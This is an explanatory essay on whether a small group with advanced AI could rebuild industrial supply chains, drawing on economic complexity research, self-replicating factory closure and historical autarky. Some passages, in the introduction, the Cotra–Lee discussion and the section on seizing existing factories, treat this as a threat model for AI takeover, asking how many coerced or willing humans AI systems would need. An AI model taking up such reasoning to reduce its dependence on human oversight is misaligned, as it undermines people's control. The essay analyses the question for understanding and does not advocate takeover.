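# How hard would it be for a small group with advanced AI to rebuild industrial supply chains?

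## What rebuilding a supply chain would involve

An industrial supply chain is all the firms, materials, machines and services that feed into a product, starting with the mining of raw materials. Modern goods depend on chains that cross many countries and draw on the know-how of millions of people, most of whom could not do one another's jobs. Advanced AI might let far fewer people do the same work, but how many fewer, and how quickly, is an open question. The question matters most for a small group, which here means anywhere from a handful to a few thousand people who control capable AI systems and some capital, but not a national economy.

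A state under embargo or a colony in space might plan for autarky, which means producing everything it uses without trade. Such plans depend on how hard it is to rebuild supply chains. The worry that AI could concentrate power also depends on this, because even a dictator today relies on the people who run the power stations and repair the machines. If AI systems themselves seized control, the difficulty of rebuilding supply chains would determine how many living humans they still needed, and for how long.

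### An electric motor, traced back

An electric car motor, for example, has a rotor with permanent magnets, a stator wound with copper wire, stacks of thin steel sheets (laminations) that guide the magnetic field, and a shaft on bearings. A small workshop can assemble these parts if someone else supplies them, but making them is harder.

The strongest common magnets are alloys of neodymium, iron and boron, often with a little dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium is a rare earth, one of 17 elements so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* describes the route from rock to magnet. Miners extract the ore, and mills crush it and concentrate the useful minerals. Chemical plants upgrade the concentrate and separate it into individual oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, the metal into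 alloy powder and the powder into magnets.

Each of these stages has its own machines. The scarce ones on the IEA's list include strip casters, which chill molten alloy into thin flakes; electrolysis cells, which turn oxide into metal; and presses that line up the grains of powder before they fuse. Very few firms outside China make such equipment, and delivery can take several years. The factory that builds the presses needs machine tools, hydraulics, control electronics and electric motors, so making motors requires motors that already exist.

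Magnets are also only one of the inputs a motor needs. According to a commentary in Power Magazine, mainstream high-frequency motors all use a special grade of electrical steel for their laminations, so a country with plenty of magnets may still be unable to make motors. Motors also need copper, wire insulation, bearings and chips to control the current.

China comes closest to having the whole magnet supply chain. According to the IEA, in 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the sintered magnets. Its refining share fell to 84% in 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. China also refines 47% of the world's copper but mines only between 2% and 8% of it, and its shares of mined cobalt and nickel are in the same range. So even a country of 1.4 billion people that dominates the magnet trade depends on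 foreign mines for the copper in its wire. The IEA concludes that no single country can develop a resilient chain of this sort in isolation. That conclusion is about chains that can compete on cost and withstand shocks, so it doesn't show that isolation is physically impossible, but it does indicate how large the task is.

The economist Leonard Read argued in *I, Pencil* that nobody on earth knows how to make even a pencil. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) says the same of computers and measures the knowledge a product requires in "personbytes", where one personbyte is the amount one person can hold. A product that takes 100 personbytes needs an organisation of at least 100 people who know different things, or a network of organisations that can pool as much knowledge. Making each person cleverer helps less than one might think, because an industrial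 society's knowledge is spread across its members, each of whom holds only a small part of it. The book contrasts this with a hunter-gatherer band, which knows vastly less in total but can live without trade partly because each member knows nearly as much as the whole band.

### Know-how, closure and scale

Some of what a motor maker knows is codified knowledge, such as the composition of a magnet alloy, which is recorded in text, drawings, data or software that anyone can copy. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but have not written down, and often cannot. For example, a technician may be able to tell from a batch of flawed magnets which furnace setting has drifted. Hausmann and colleagues argue that most productive knowledge is tacit, reasoning that poor countries would catch up very quickly if it were all codified. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because lack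 of capital or bad government could also slow a country down.

A capability is any input that a product needs and that more of another input cannot replace. For example, a motor firm with no one who can make bearings gains nothing by hiring ten more people to wind copper. In *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025) count skills, technologies, institutions and infrastructure as capabilities. A popular analogy compares production to Scrabble, with products as words and capabilities as letters. Economists use this idea to infer a country's capabilities from its exports.

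Engineers who design self-copying factories use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and control equipment that a productive system can make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) distinguishes three kinds, following a 1980 NASA study of lunar factories. Qualitative closure means the system can make every part, quantitative closure means it can make enough of each, and throughput closure means it can make them fast enough. A plant that can make good bearings, but only one a month, fails if its machines wear out two a month. According to the NASA study, closure is hard to reach because filling a gap in the list of parts requires another machine, and building and running that machine may create new gaps.

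Ford's River Rouge works, begun in 1918 outside Detroit, is an example of high closure. It made cars from ore, coal, timber and rubber supplied by Ford's own mines, forests and plantations. Freitas and Merkle put its closure at nearly 100%, but that figure is for making cars. A plant that copies itself must also make its own presses, furnaces and railway, a much longer list of products.

Designers who cannot get a self-copying system to make all its own parts usually plan to import the rest. They call these few imported parts, such as chips or ball bearings, "vitamins", after the vitamin C that human bodies need but cannot make. Early studies of manufacturing in space put attainable closure at 90–96%. At 96%, a lunar factory needs only 4% of the cargo it would otherwise need from Earth. But parts that make up little of the weight can account for much of the difficulty. Freitas and Merkle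 estimate that a machine for making chips may weigh some 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips it contains, so a factory that made its own chips would need tons of extra equipment to avoid importing a few ounces of them.

A small group would also be limited by minimum efficient scale, the smallest plant size at which a process works at tolerable cost. The IEA reports that magnet projects outside China cost more to build and run, partly because they are smaller. A group of a thousand people might need only a few hundred kilograms of magnets a year, but it could not expect a rare earth separation plant shrunk to that scale to work as well. The ore that supplies the magnet metals also yields a lot of cerium and lanthanum. A large economy can try to sell these, but a small group would mostly have to store them.

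### Four levels of self-sufficiency

"Self-sufficient" can describe a hobbyist's garage or an entire civilisation. Four levels keep the cases apart.

1. **Assembling from bought parts.** The group buys magnets, wire, laminations and bearings and builds motors from them.
2. **Making most parts but buying vitamins.** It casts the housings, turns the shafts and winds the coils, and still buys magnets, bearings and control chips.
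3. **Maintaining everything one has without trade.** It can replace every part that wears out, in the motors and also in the machines, mines and power plants behind them.
4. **Growing without trade.** It makes all these things faster than they wear out, so that its stock of industry expands.

The difficulty depends heavily on the level. Level 1 needs no AI, since small firms already operate there. Level 2 is a matter of degree, because a group can go from making half its parts to making nine-tenths and stop wherever the next part costs too much. The step from level 2 to level 3 is the hardest because the group can no longer choose only the easy parts. It has to make the hardest item on its list, even if it needs very little of it.

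For a group that relies on AI for its engineering, that list includes the processors the AI runs on, because the group loses its engineers when the chips fail. People without computers could in principle settle for a simpler set of goods and keep producing those.

A group at level 2 with a warehouse of spare bearings and chips can operate as if it had reached level 3 until they run out. Storage can be cheap. The IEA estimates the net operating cost of a stockpile covering a year of exposed magnet and rare-earth imports, for every country except China, at around $200 million. Stocks help much less with level 4, because a growing industry uses them up faster each year.

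Freitas and Merkle cite the factories of the United States as proof that level 4 is possible, since as a set they can evidently make more factories. But those factories buy from abroad. The world economy is a safer example because it has no outside suppliers, though it employs several billion people.

### Four obstacles

Lack of knowledge is the obstacle that AI can directly reduce. The personbyte limits how much one person can know, but a single AI system can hold the codified knowledge of metallurgy, chemistry and motor design together, and the group can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Some of the knowledge it needs can't be looked up. The IEA identifies gaps outside China in knowledge of how to leach certain clays, in the equilibrium data for separating rare earths from one another, and in the empirical knowledge needed to make industrial-quality magnets. An AI system would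 have to learn these things from people who know them or from experiments.

Somebody also has to do the physical work. AI can help through robots or through AI-directed human labour, in which people follow step-by-step instructions from an AI. Estimates of how many people this would take are so far guesswork. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people with cameras and earpieces, alongside millions of robots, could one day keep a population of AI systems running. Lee thinks that number is far too low because the tasks left to humans are in many different places. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, for example, someone has to be at that mine. Neither has an actual count. Cotra says the number matters a great deal for judging the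 danger of a takeover, because if a few thousand people or fewer were enough, coerced people or willing defectors could fill the posts.

AI can help only indirectly with equipment and materials. AI can't create a neodymium deposit where there is none, and even if it designs a strip caster, the group still has to build or buy one. Meeting the magnet demand that the IEA expects outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. A small group would need only a tiny fraction of that output, but its costs wouldn't fall proportionally, because plants below the minimum efficient scale cost more per unit of output.

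The group can, however, design around some shortages. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers worked together to use less, and the country's total rare-earth demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level. A group short of magnets could build induction motors, which use none, although it would still need copper and electrical steel. Counting the parts in today's products therefore somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the group would choose designs that suit the materials it has.

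Even if the group solved every other problem, rebuilding would still take time. Concrete has to cure, ore bodies need drilling, and testing whether a bearing lasts five years can take years even when the test is accelerated. AI can reduce the number of failed attempts and plan for more of the work to happen in parallel. It cannot do much about steps that must happen in order, and the loops in the supply chain create many of these. For example, the group needs a press before it can make the magnet, and a motor before it can make the press.

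### Three starting points

Where the group begins changes which obstacles matter most. Building from nothing means starting with raw materials and hand tools, and all four obstacles apply at once. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried something close to this when he set out to reproduce a toaster from a British chain store. According to *The Toaster Project*, the V&A museum's record of the work, the original cost £3.94, and Thwaites spent £1,187.54, about 300 times as much, on a replacement made from materials found or produced in Britain. Dezeen reports that it took nine months, even after he cut the hundred or so materials in the original down to five. He also used some manufactured goods, since one of his smelting furnaces was made from hairdryers and a chimney pot. One artist's project is weak evidence about a well-funded group with AI, but it does show how much even a determined amateur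 relies on the existing economy.

Building inside a working world economy is far easier. The group can order machine tools, hire consultants and buy whatever it cannot yet make, and every industrialising country has started this way. But sellers can refuse to supply it. In April 2025 China put export controls on seven heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. According to the IEA, shipments fell sharply within two months, and some carmakers abroad cut production or briefly shut plants. If the group alarmed its suppliers, they might cut it off in the same way, leaving its set of machines half-finished. Robin Hanson's 1999 essay on "dreams of autarky", excerpted on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that futurists habitually expect too much independence from outside suppliers.

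Taking over existing factories removes most of the equipment problem and much of the wait. Stories of conquest or AI takeover usually start this way, with the factories intact and their workers dead, gone or unwilling. The main difficulty is then finding the knowledge and labor to run the factories. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because the thousands of people who knew which settings keep a particular machine from failing would be gone. Cotra replies that AI systems may by then have trained on that know-how, since automating it is profitable, or may learn fast enough from textbooks and trial and error to recover it. Only the first possibility requires companies to have automated those jobs before a takeover. They would need to have done so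 not just in chip fabs but also in the mines, chemical works and toolmakers that supply them, where the profit from automation may be much smaller.

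## What trade statistics say about distributed know-how

Nobody has a list of the capabilities that go into an electric motor, let alone a whole economy, so economists infer how much know-how a country has from what it exports. A country that exports jet engines, for example, must have people who can cast turbine blades. This approach, known as economic complexity research, offers the broadest evidence on how productive knowledge is distributed and how places acquire more of it. Its founders wanted to explain why some countries grow rich, so applying their results to a thousand people with AI takes some care.

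### From an export table to a complexity score

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each country and a column for each product. Each cell holds the value of that country's exports of that product. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2026) uses a table with 228 economies and 5,047 products. Export values are hard to compare across countries because the countries differ so much in size. China exports more than $2 trillion of goods a year and Vanuatu less than $200 million (Hidalgo, 2022, *Knowledge is non-fungible*). China therefore outsells Vanuatu in almost everything, including goods that China isn't especially good at making.

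Economists correct for size with a ratio called revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which Béla Balassa proposed in 1965:

RCA = (the product's share of the country's exports) ÷ (the product's share of world exports)

If bearings make up 2% of a country's exports and 0.5% of world exports, for example, the country's RCA in bearings is 4. Analysts usually say a country specialises in a product when its RCA is at least 1. They then replace the export table with one that has a 1 wherever a country specialises in a product and a 0 everywhere else.

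Adding up a country's row gives its diversity, the number of products it specialises in. Adding up a product's column gives its ubiquity, the number of countries that specialise in it. Neither number is a good measure of know-how by itself. For instance, few countries export uranium ore, mainly because few have deposits.

The economic complexity index (ECI) gets around this by scoring countries and products in terms of each other. A country's score is the average score of the products it specialises in. A product's score, the product complexity index (PCI), is the average score of the countries that specialise in it. In symbols:

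ECI_c = (1/M_c) × Σ_p M_cp × PCI_p

PCI_p = (1/M_p) × Σ_c M_cp × ECI_c

Here M_cp is the 1 or 0 in the simplified table, M_c is the country's diversity and M_p is the product's ubiquity. Uranium ore has a low score because the countries that specialise in it mostly export other low-scoring products.

The definition is circular, but it has a solution. Hidalgo and Stojkoski give an example with five countries and six products. Two countries specialise in the three demanding products, two in the three easy ones, and one in all six. If the countries start with scores of 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0, respectively, each demanding product scores 2/3, the average of 1, 1 and 0, and each easy product scores −2/3. Averaging each country's product scores then gives 2/3, 2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and 0. These are the starting scores multiplied by 2/3, so the starting scores are a solution. (Giving every country the same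 score would also work, but it wouldn't distinguish between countries, so analysts discard that solution and take the next one, which is the second eigenvector of a matrix that links countries with similar exports.) The country that specialises in all six products scores in the middle, so the index isn't just a count of products.

*Complexity*, a survey from Harvard's Growth Lab (Chacua and Hartog, 2026), gives the scores for 2024. Japan ranks first at 1.69, followed by Switzerland, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. Chad ranks last of 146 at −3.52. Among products, photographic plates and film score highest, just ahead of machinery for making semiconductors and electronics, and cocoa beans score lowest.

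A product's score in these rankings reflects how rare the know-how behind it is, not how much anyone needs it. Tin ore ranks second from last out of 1,229 products, yet electronics makers rely on tin for solder. A country with a high score is also not necessarily self-sufficient, because such countries tend to leave simple goods to others. In Hidalgo and Stojkoski's model, the countries with the most capabilities make a narrower range of products than countries slightly below them, which fits the high scores of small, specialised economies such as Singapore and Switzerland. Those countries can concentrate on difficult goods because they import simple ones, whereas a group without trade would have to make both.

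### Why a few gaps matter so much

The index is based on the theory that a product needs many capabilities at once. If a product needs k capabilities, and a group has each one with probability r, independently of the others, then the chance that the group has them all is r^k. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this formula and called it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The physicist William Shockley had already used the formula in 1957 to explain why some researchers are so much more productive than others. Hidalgo and Stojkoski's model generalizes it by also letting products differ in how likely they are to need each capability.

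| Chance of having each capability (r) | Product needs 10 | Product needs 50 | Product needs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 37% |

A group with 90% of the capabilities it needs has only a 1 in 200 chance of being able to make a product that requires 50 of them, so an AI with good general knowledge of engineering may not be enough to replace an industry. But raising the share from 90% to 99% makes success more than a hundred times as likely. An AI system that is slightly better than its predecessor at each task could therefore greatly expand what a group can build.

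The formula gives the chance that a group starts with every capability, not the chance that it eventually succeeds. At r = 0.9, the group lacks about five of the 50 capabilities on average. Once it identifies them, it can try to learn them, hire people who have them or buy the parts that require them. It can also change the design. A version of the product that needed only 25 capabilities would raise the chance of having them all from 0.5% to 7%.

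The distribution of the gaps also matters. If a group is certain to have 40 of the 50 capabilities and has an even chance of having each of the other ten, its average is still 0.9, but its chance of having all 50 falls to 0.1%. A group whose AI has read every metallurgy textbook but has never run a furnace could be in roughly this position. Hidalgo makes a similar point with the Scrabble analogy in *What AI Can't Learn with César Hidalgo*, an interview on the podcast AI Snacks with Romy and Roby. He says AI gives a player plenty of Rs, As and Ts but no Us or Es. Work that needs only the plentiful letters speeds up dramatically, and work that needs the missing ones becomes the bottleneck.

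The formula implies that a single missing capability prevents production. Trade data can rule out one alternative, in which a country's output of each product is just its general level of know-how multiplied by a factor for how hard the product is. If that were true, every country would export the same mix of goods, every RCA would equal 1, and there would be no index to calculate. Countries in fact specialise, so know-how must matter more for some products than for others.

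But Hidalgo and Stojkoski also show that the index can rank countries correctly under several different assumptions, including one where a country that lacks the key input still produces something, so its success doesn't prove that lacking any one input always prevents production. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (Huang and Chen, 2025) presents a model in which capabilities can partly substitute for one another, and the capability measures derived from that model predict growth better than the standard index does. This is some reason to think that r^k is too pessimistic for real products, though it doesn't show by how much for any particular product.

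### What one person can know

Groups lack capabilities largely because each member can hold only a limited amount of know-how, which Cesar Hidalgo calls a personbyte. Zuckerman (2011), in *Cesar Hidalgo on personbytes and knowledge networks*, reports a talk in which Hidalgo applied the idea to a root canal. The dentist holds only part of the knowledge the operation requires, and the rest is in the tools, which dentists don't usually know how to make. A group that buys a dental drill benefits from the maker's know-how without having to learn it, but if the drill breaks after trade has stopped, the group needs that know-how itself.

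Hidalgo's other main claim is that knowledge is non-fungible, meaning that one piece can't stand in for another. A skilled pianist and a skilled surgeon would both fail if they swapped jobs. So it makes little sense to add up knowledge like tons of steel. Hidalgo compares it to an alphabet. If only the number of letters mattered, "dog", "bet" and "log" would be the same word.

Hidalgo (2025) supposes in *The Infinite Alphabet* that there are 1,000 industries and 1,000 occupations, and that a chemist in a candy factory knows different things from a chemist in a copper mine. That gives a million kinds of know-how, the "letters" of the title, so in a world with a billion workers, about 1,000 people on average would have each kind.

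Hidalgo uses these numbers to explain why professional circles are so small, but they can also help us think about the smallest self-sufficient society. If one person of each kind were enough, and nobody could do two jobs, it would need about a million workers. To manage with a few thousand, it would need AI to do the work of more than 99% of the kinds. These numbers are only illustrative. Some combinations don't exist (Hidalgo's example is a hair stylist in a pastry shop), and many others overlap, since an accountant at a steel mill could probably learn to do the books at a glassworks fairly quickly. A million workers could also be too few, because one person of each kind might not be able to do all the work.

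In Thought Economics' interview *César Hidalgo on The Laws of Knowledge*, Hidalgo gives a historical example of how many people were brought in to start making a simple product. He says John Hughes brought about 100 people and seven ships of equipment to set up ironmaking at what is now Donetsk, then an empty plain in the Russian Empire. At first the works only had to make pig iron, one of the simplest forms of the metal.

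### Which part of the limit AI would remove

Know-how is non-fungible, meaning one piece can't substitute for another, and much of it is tacit, meaning it is hard to write down. These are separate obstacles to its spread. Even if every worker on earth wrote down everything they knew, a small group without AI would still be stuck, because its members couldn't learn it all and a few missing pieces could ruin the result. An AI system that held most written knowledge would help with this problem.

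*Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity* (2018) traces the theory of economic complexity to limits on how well people reason and how much they can learn and pass on. AI loosens the limit on learning, at least for knowledge that exists as text or data.

AI could also change how knowledge passes between workers. A human expert can train only a few apprentices at a time, whereas copying a trained AI system takes minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) argues that AI systems hold something close to tacit knowledge, because they learn from examples patterns that nobody can fully write out as rules. Machines can copy this knowledge even though people can't read it. Using it still takes computing power, so a group that relies on AI would be limited less by what each person can know and more by how many chips it can run.

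The harder question is how the AI system acquires the tacit knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) are more optimistic. They reply that AI increasingly extracts such knowledge from records of people at work, such as transcripts, eye-tracking data and driverless cars' sensor logs, and that it can process far more information than any human planner. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers.

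If they are right, a small group at the centre could direct much more of an economy than any past planner could. But their examples come mostly from language, images, driving, finance and retail, which produce huge amounts of digital data. Someone who has spent 20 years keeping a rare earth separation plant stable may have left little record of that work except a logbook. In their model, local knowledge and the equipment it applies to are also useless without each other, so extracting the know-how of a plant's operators is of limited use to a group that doesn't control a similar plant.

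There is also know-how that no individual holds. In the Thought Economics interview, Hidalgo says that laboratory experiments have found knowledge in the connections among people, such as who works well with whom and which tools suit which task. An AI that questioned every worker in a factory separately could miss some of this knowledge. Copies of one AI system might coordinate more easily than people do, but they would still have to work out which arrangement suits a particular plant.

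Development researchers disagree about how much access to AI will help countries that are behind. Moscatelli and Hamdan-Livramento (2025), in *Rethinking Innovation*, write up a conversation with Ricardo Hausmann, who developed the complexity index with Hidalgo. They say that AI promises to make knowledge more accessible around the world and could speed up the spread of capabilities. Imam and Temple (2026) are more cautious in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They argue that whether AI helps poor countries catch up depends less on access than on the capacity to use new knowledge productively. They point out that new technology can spread widely without closing productivity gaps.

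Imam and Temple base their argument on experience with technologies that people had to learn to use. Advanced AI might supply some of the ability to use them, by planning the work, noticing mistakes and telling people what to do next. If it can do this in a foundry as well as in an office, their warning applies less to a small group. If it can't, the group resembles a poor country that has access to technical knowledge but lacks the ability to use it.

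### How countries move into new products

A group that can't do everything at once has to decide what to learn first. The most relevant evidence is on relatedness, the tendency of countries to start making products similar to those they already make.

Economists measure how close two products are by how often the same countries specialise in both. Suppose 40 countries specialise in coats, 30 in shirts, and 24 in both. Then 60% of the coat specialists also specialise in shirts, and 80% of the shirt specialists also specialise in coats. The proximity of the two products is the smaller figure, 0.6. Analysts then calculate a country's density around a product it doesn't yet specialise in. One common version adds up the proximities between that product and those the country already specialises in, then divides by the sum of its proximities to all products. Density is 0 if the country specialises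 in none of the related products and 1 if it specialises in all of them.

Connecting the close pairs gives a network called the product space. As Chacua and Hartog describe it, machinery and chemicals form a dense core, while raw materials lie on a sparse edge. A country that exports mostly raw materials therefore has few new products it can easily move into. Hausmann's favourite example of a successful path is Finland, which went from cutting wood to making machines that cut wood, then to automated machines, and eventually to Nokia's mobile phones.

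Researchers have found this pattern in many countries and regions, but the size of the effect is harder to estimate. Moon and colleagues tested it on the World Trade Organization's list of 103 "AI-enabling" goods, which are the equipment, components and materials behind AI systems. For each of 141 economies, they averaged density multiplied by complexity across the goods it didn't yet specialise in. They compared exports in 2007–2011 with exports in 2019–2023, adjusting for income, overall complexity and the starting level of each outcome.

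Economies that started 0.1 higher on this measure later increased these goods' share of their exports by about 1.6 percentage points more. That is a moderate gain for a large difference in starting score. In 2023, South Korea's most promising remaining product (optical instruments for inspecting semiconductors) scored 0.21, and Vietnam's (memory chips) scored 0.12.

The result for new specialisations is weaker. A head start of 0.1 was associated with about 1.6 extra products out of the 103, but the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero (p = 0.13). This outcome is the most relevant to a small group, which would need to make things it has never made before. The result suggests that relatedness is a loose guide to which products a country can enter, though one study of one set of goods can't overturn the wider literature.

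Countries sometimes jump further, as Meiji Japan did. Chacua and Hartog note that a place may need outsiders, such as firms and entrepreneurs, to bring in capabilities it lacks. An AI system could fill part of this role because it would bring knowledge of every well-documented industry.

### Does complexity predict growth?

The main evidence that the index captures something real about know-how, and doesn't just rearrange export data, is that it predicts economic growth. According to Chacua and Hartog, it often predicts growth better than years of schooling or the quality of institutions. The pattern is clearest in countries where complexity and income don't match. In the early 2000s, China, Vietnam and Poland all had more complex exports than their incomes would suggest, and all three then grew for years. Several countries that were rich mainly because of natural resources have since lost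 ground.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski explain this by adding wages to their model. In it, a country's capabilities determine the wage its output can support, and a country that pays less tends to catch up. The explanation is plausible, but examples picked with hindsight are weak evidence, and the survey doesn't report how much extra growth goes with a given rise in complexity. An alternative index called Fitness limits a product's score according to the least capable countries that export it, on the reasoning that if they can make it, it can't be very hard to make. Huang and Chen report that Fitness and some simpler measures have forecast growth better than the original index. So the broad claim that exports contain information about future income is better supported than any one method of extracting that information.

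Even a perfect forecast of growth would not establish whether a place could manage without trade. China, Vietnam and Poland grew while buying foreign machines and selling to foreign customers. Their success shows that a country with many capabilities can acquire more when it trades with the rest of the world.

### What exports cannot show

Nobody in this literature observes capabilities directly. Huang and Chen, who use these methods themselves, note that it isn't settled whether more complex products require more capabilities, or whether products with similar scores require similar capabilities. So nobody can look up the value of k in r^k for a motor or a magnet.

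Exports can also make a country look less capable than it is. They show what it can sell competitively at world prices, while a group facing a cutoff only needs to make a product at a tolerable cost. In 2023 China specialised in 66 of the 103 AI-enabling goods, more than Japan (64), Germany (61) or the United States (53). It may make the other 37 for use at home, or export them in smaller amounts than its size would suggest. The United States exports less of these goods as a group than its overall trade would predict, but few people would say it lacks the know-how to make them.

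Export figures can also overstate a country's know-how, because they record the full value of a product, including parts bought from abroad. A country that assembles phones from imported chips and screens appears to be good at making phones. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that gross exports don't show how much of the value a country added itself. For a group that wants to replace its suppliers, the imported parts may be the hardest to make.

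The data are also thinnest for populations close in size to a small group. Researchers usually drop very small countries such as Tuvalu and Vanuatu because their figures are too erratic. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, is closer in size to a small group than almost any country that remains in the rankings, and even Tuvalu depends heavily on imports. Without AI, a group of 1,000 people can't keep a few specialists in each of many fields and train replacements when they retire, as a country of five million can.

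Finally, the trade data come from a world in which people did nearly all the learning. Moon and colleagues' figures end in 2023 and the Growth Lab's rankings in 2024, before AI could have done much to change what countries export, so some of the patterns may not last. A country that makes shirts can easily start making coats, partly because its workers can already sew and partly because it already has sewing machines, cloth and customers. AI might teach a new workforce to sew much faster, but the group would still need the machines and the cloth. Export tables show only that countries that export shirts tend to export coats too, so we can't use them to work out how much of the advantage came from the workers' skills and how much from the equipment.

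## What happened to countries cut off from trade

Export tables describe countries that trade, so they are of little use for judging what happens when a country has to make everything itself. Several countries have come close to that, by choice or because others stopped selling to them. Two nineteenth-century cases are clear enough for economists to estimate the economic loss. Japan kept out nearly all foreign goods until Western powers forced it to trade, and the United States closed its own ports for 14 months.

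### Japan before and after 1859

From 1639 Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and let in only a few Dutch and Chinese ships. By the mid-1840s the country exported about 1.2 cents' worth of goods per person a year. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853, trade opened in 1859, and within seven years Japan had virtually free trade.

Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, estimated how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed by trading. They scaled down Japan's actual imports and exports from 1868–75 to fit the smaller economy of the early 1850s and valued them at the prices Japanese buyers paid before the country opened to trade. At those prices, the imports were worth more than the exports. The difference is an upper limit on the gain from trade, because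 moving land and workers into silk and tea for export could have raised the cost of producing them.

The gain from trade came to about 0.22 gold ryo per person. Nobody recorded Japan's GDP in those years, so Bernhofen and Brown worked forward from a regional estimate for 1840 and backward from a national one for around 1880. This put GDP between 2.4 and 4.1 ryo per person, and they conclude that isolation cost Japan at most 8 or 9% of GDP.

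They attribute nearly two-thirds of the gain to woollens and muskets, although these made up only about a fifth of imports. Japan had no sheep, and its gunmakers had made little progress in two centuries. It could make most other things reasonably well, so importing them saved much less.

The loss of 8 or 9% after 200 years of isolation includes only the forgone benefit of trading goods made with the techniques Japan already had. In the 1850s Japanese workers still spun cotton by hand, much as Europeans had a century earlier, and made iron in small batches by methods reminiscent of fifteenth-century Europe. An older estimate by the economist J. Richard Huber put the gain from opening at up to 65%. Bernhofen and Brown reject it, partly because it covers years when Western technology was starting to arrive. That is a good reason to exclude those years from a study of trade in goods, but missing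 techniques matter a great deal to someone who wants to rebuild an industry. Bernhofen and Brown themselves think the long-run effects of trade are probably much larger than the ones they measured.

Lack of information doesn't fully explain the lag. The Dutch told the Japanese about many of the new Western technologies, but hardly any came into use. The historian Erich Pauer, whom Bernhofen and Brown cite, argues that Japanese craftsmen didn't yet have the skills to absorb them.

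### The American embargo of 1807–09

In December 1807 Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in American ones. President Jefferson had asked for the embargo to protect American ships, which the British navy was seizing, and to put pressure on Britain. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used the embargo to measure the economic loss from a sudden cutoff in trade. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million. Imports fell less, from $85 million to $45 million, because ships already abroad could still bring goods home. The prices of the main export crops fell by about 27%, and import prices rose by about a third.

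Irwin's estimate is based on these price changes. At embargo prices, the goods that Americans imported in 1807 would have cost 1.33 × $85.1 million, or about $113 million. Their exports and shipping services would have earned 0.73 × $90.8 million, or about $66 million. The embargo would therefore have cost $47 million if trade had stopped completely and Americans had not changed what they made or bought. Irwin then subtracts about $14 million for the imports that still got through, money from abroad, and shifts in production and consumption. That leaves $33 million, or 4.9% of gross national product (GNP), in an economy where exports and shipping earned about 13% of GNP.

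The result stays between 4.2% and 5.5% whether one assumes more or less substitution. However, Irwin (2001) put the cost at 8% in an earlier draft of the same paper, so the exact figure depends on choices that reasonable economists could make differently.

Nearly half of American imports were things like sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which producers on the East Coast couldn't easily start making. Cotton cloth, glass and iron were easier to replace because Americans already made them, as research on relatedness predicts. Philadelphia's workshops turned out more carpets, cloth, glass, soap and chemicals. But an index of national industrial production shows almost no change in the industries that competed with imports. The index leaves out blacksmiths, glass blowers and household weavers, who may have done much of the extra work. Fourteen months was also too short to build up a new industry.

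### Inferring the cost from trade data

Because countries so rarely close their borders, economists usually estimate the cost of autarky from the trade of open economies. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, set out the standard formula:

G = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

G is the share of real income a country would lose without trade, and λ is the share of its spending that goes to its own goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and home goods. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare set it at 5, so a 1% rise in the cost of importing cuts imports by about 5% relative to purchases of home goods.

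Their results for 2008 imply that λ was about 0.913 in the United States and 0.655 in Hungary. The American loss is therefore 1 − 0.913^(1/5), or 1.8%, and the Hungarian loss is 1 − 0.655^(1/5), or 8.1%. If foreign goods were harder to replace and the elasticity ε were 2 instead of 5, the losses would be 4.4% and 19%.

This version treats the economy as a single industry. A more realistic one divides it into many, some of which depend heavily on imports. The most realistic version also counts traded inputs, the goods that firms buy from abroad to make other goods. If a country loses its foreign bearings, its machines cost more, and so does everything that the machines make, including bearings. With one industry, the formula becomes 1 − λ^(1/(ε(1 − α))), where α is the share of inputs in production costs. If inputs are half of costs, Hungary's loss nearly doubles, from 8.1% to about 16%. Combining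 inputs with many industries raises it much further:

| Estimated loss of real income without trade | One industry | Many industries | Many industries with traded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| China | 2.6% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| Russia | 2.4% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| Hungary | 8.1% | 29.8% | 53.5% |

Large economies generally lose less, but size isn't the only factor. The model predicts a large loss when a country imports nearly everything it uses in some industry, or when the foreign goods in that industry are hard to replace.

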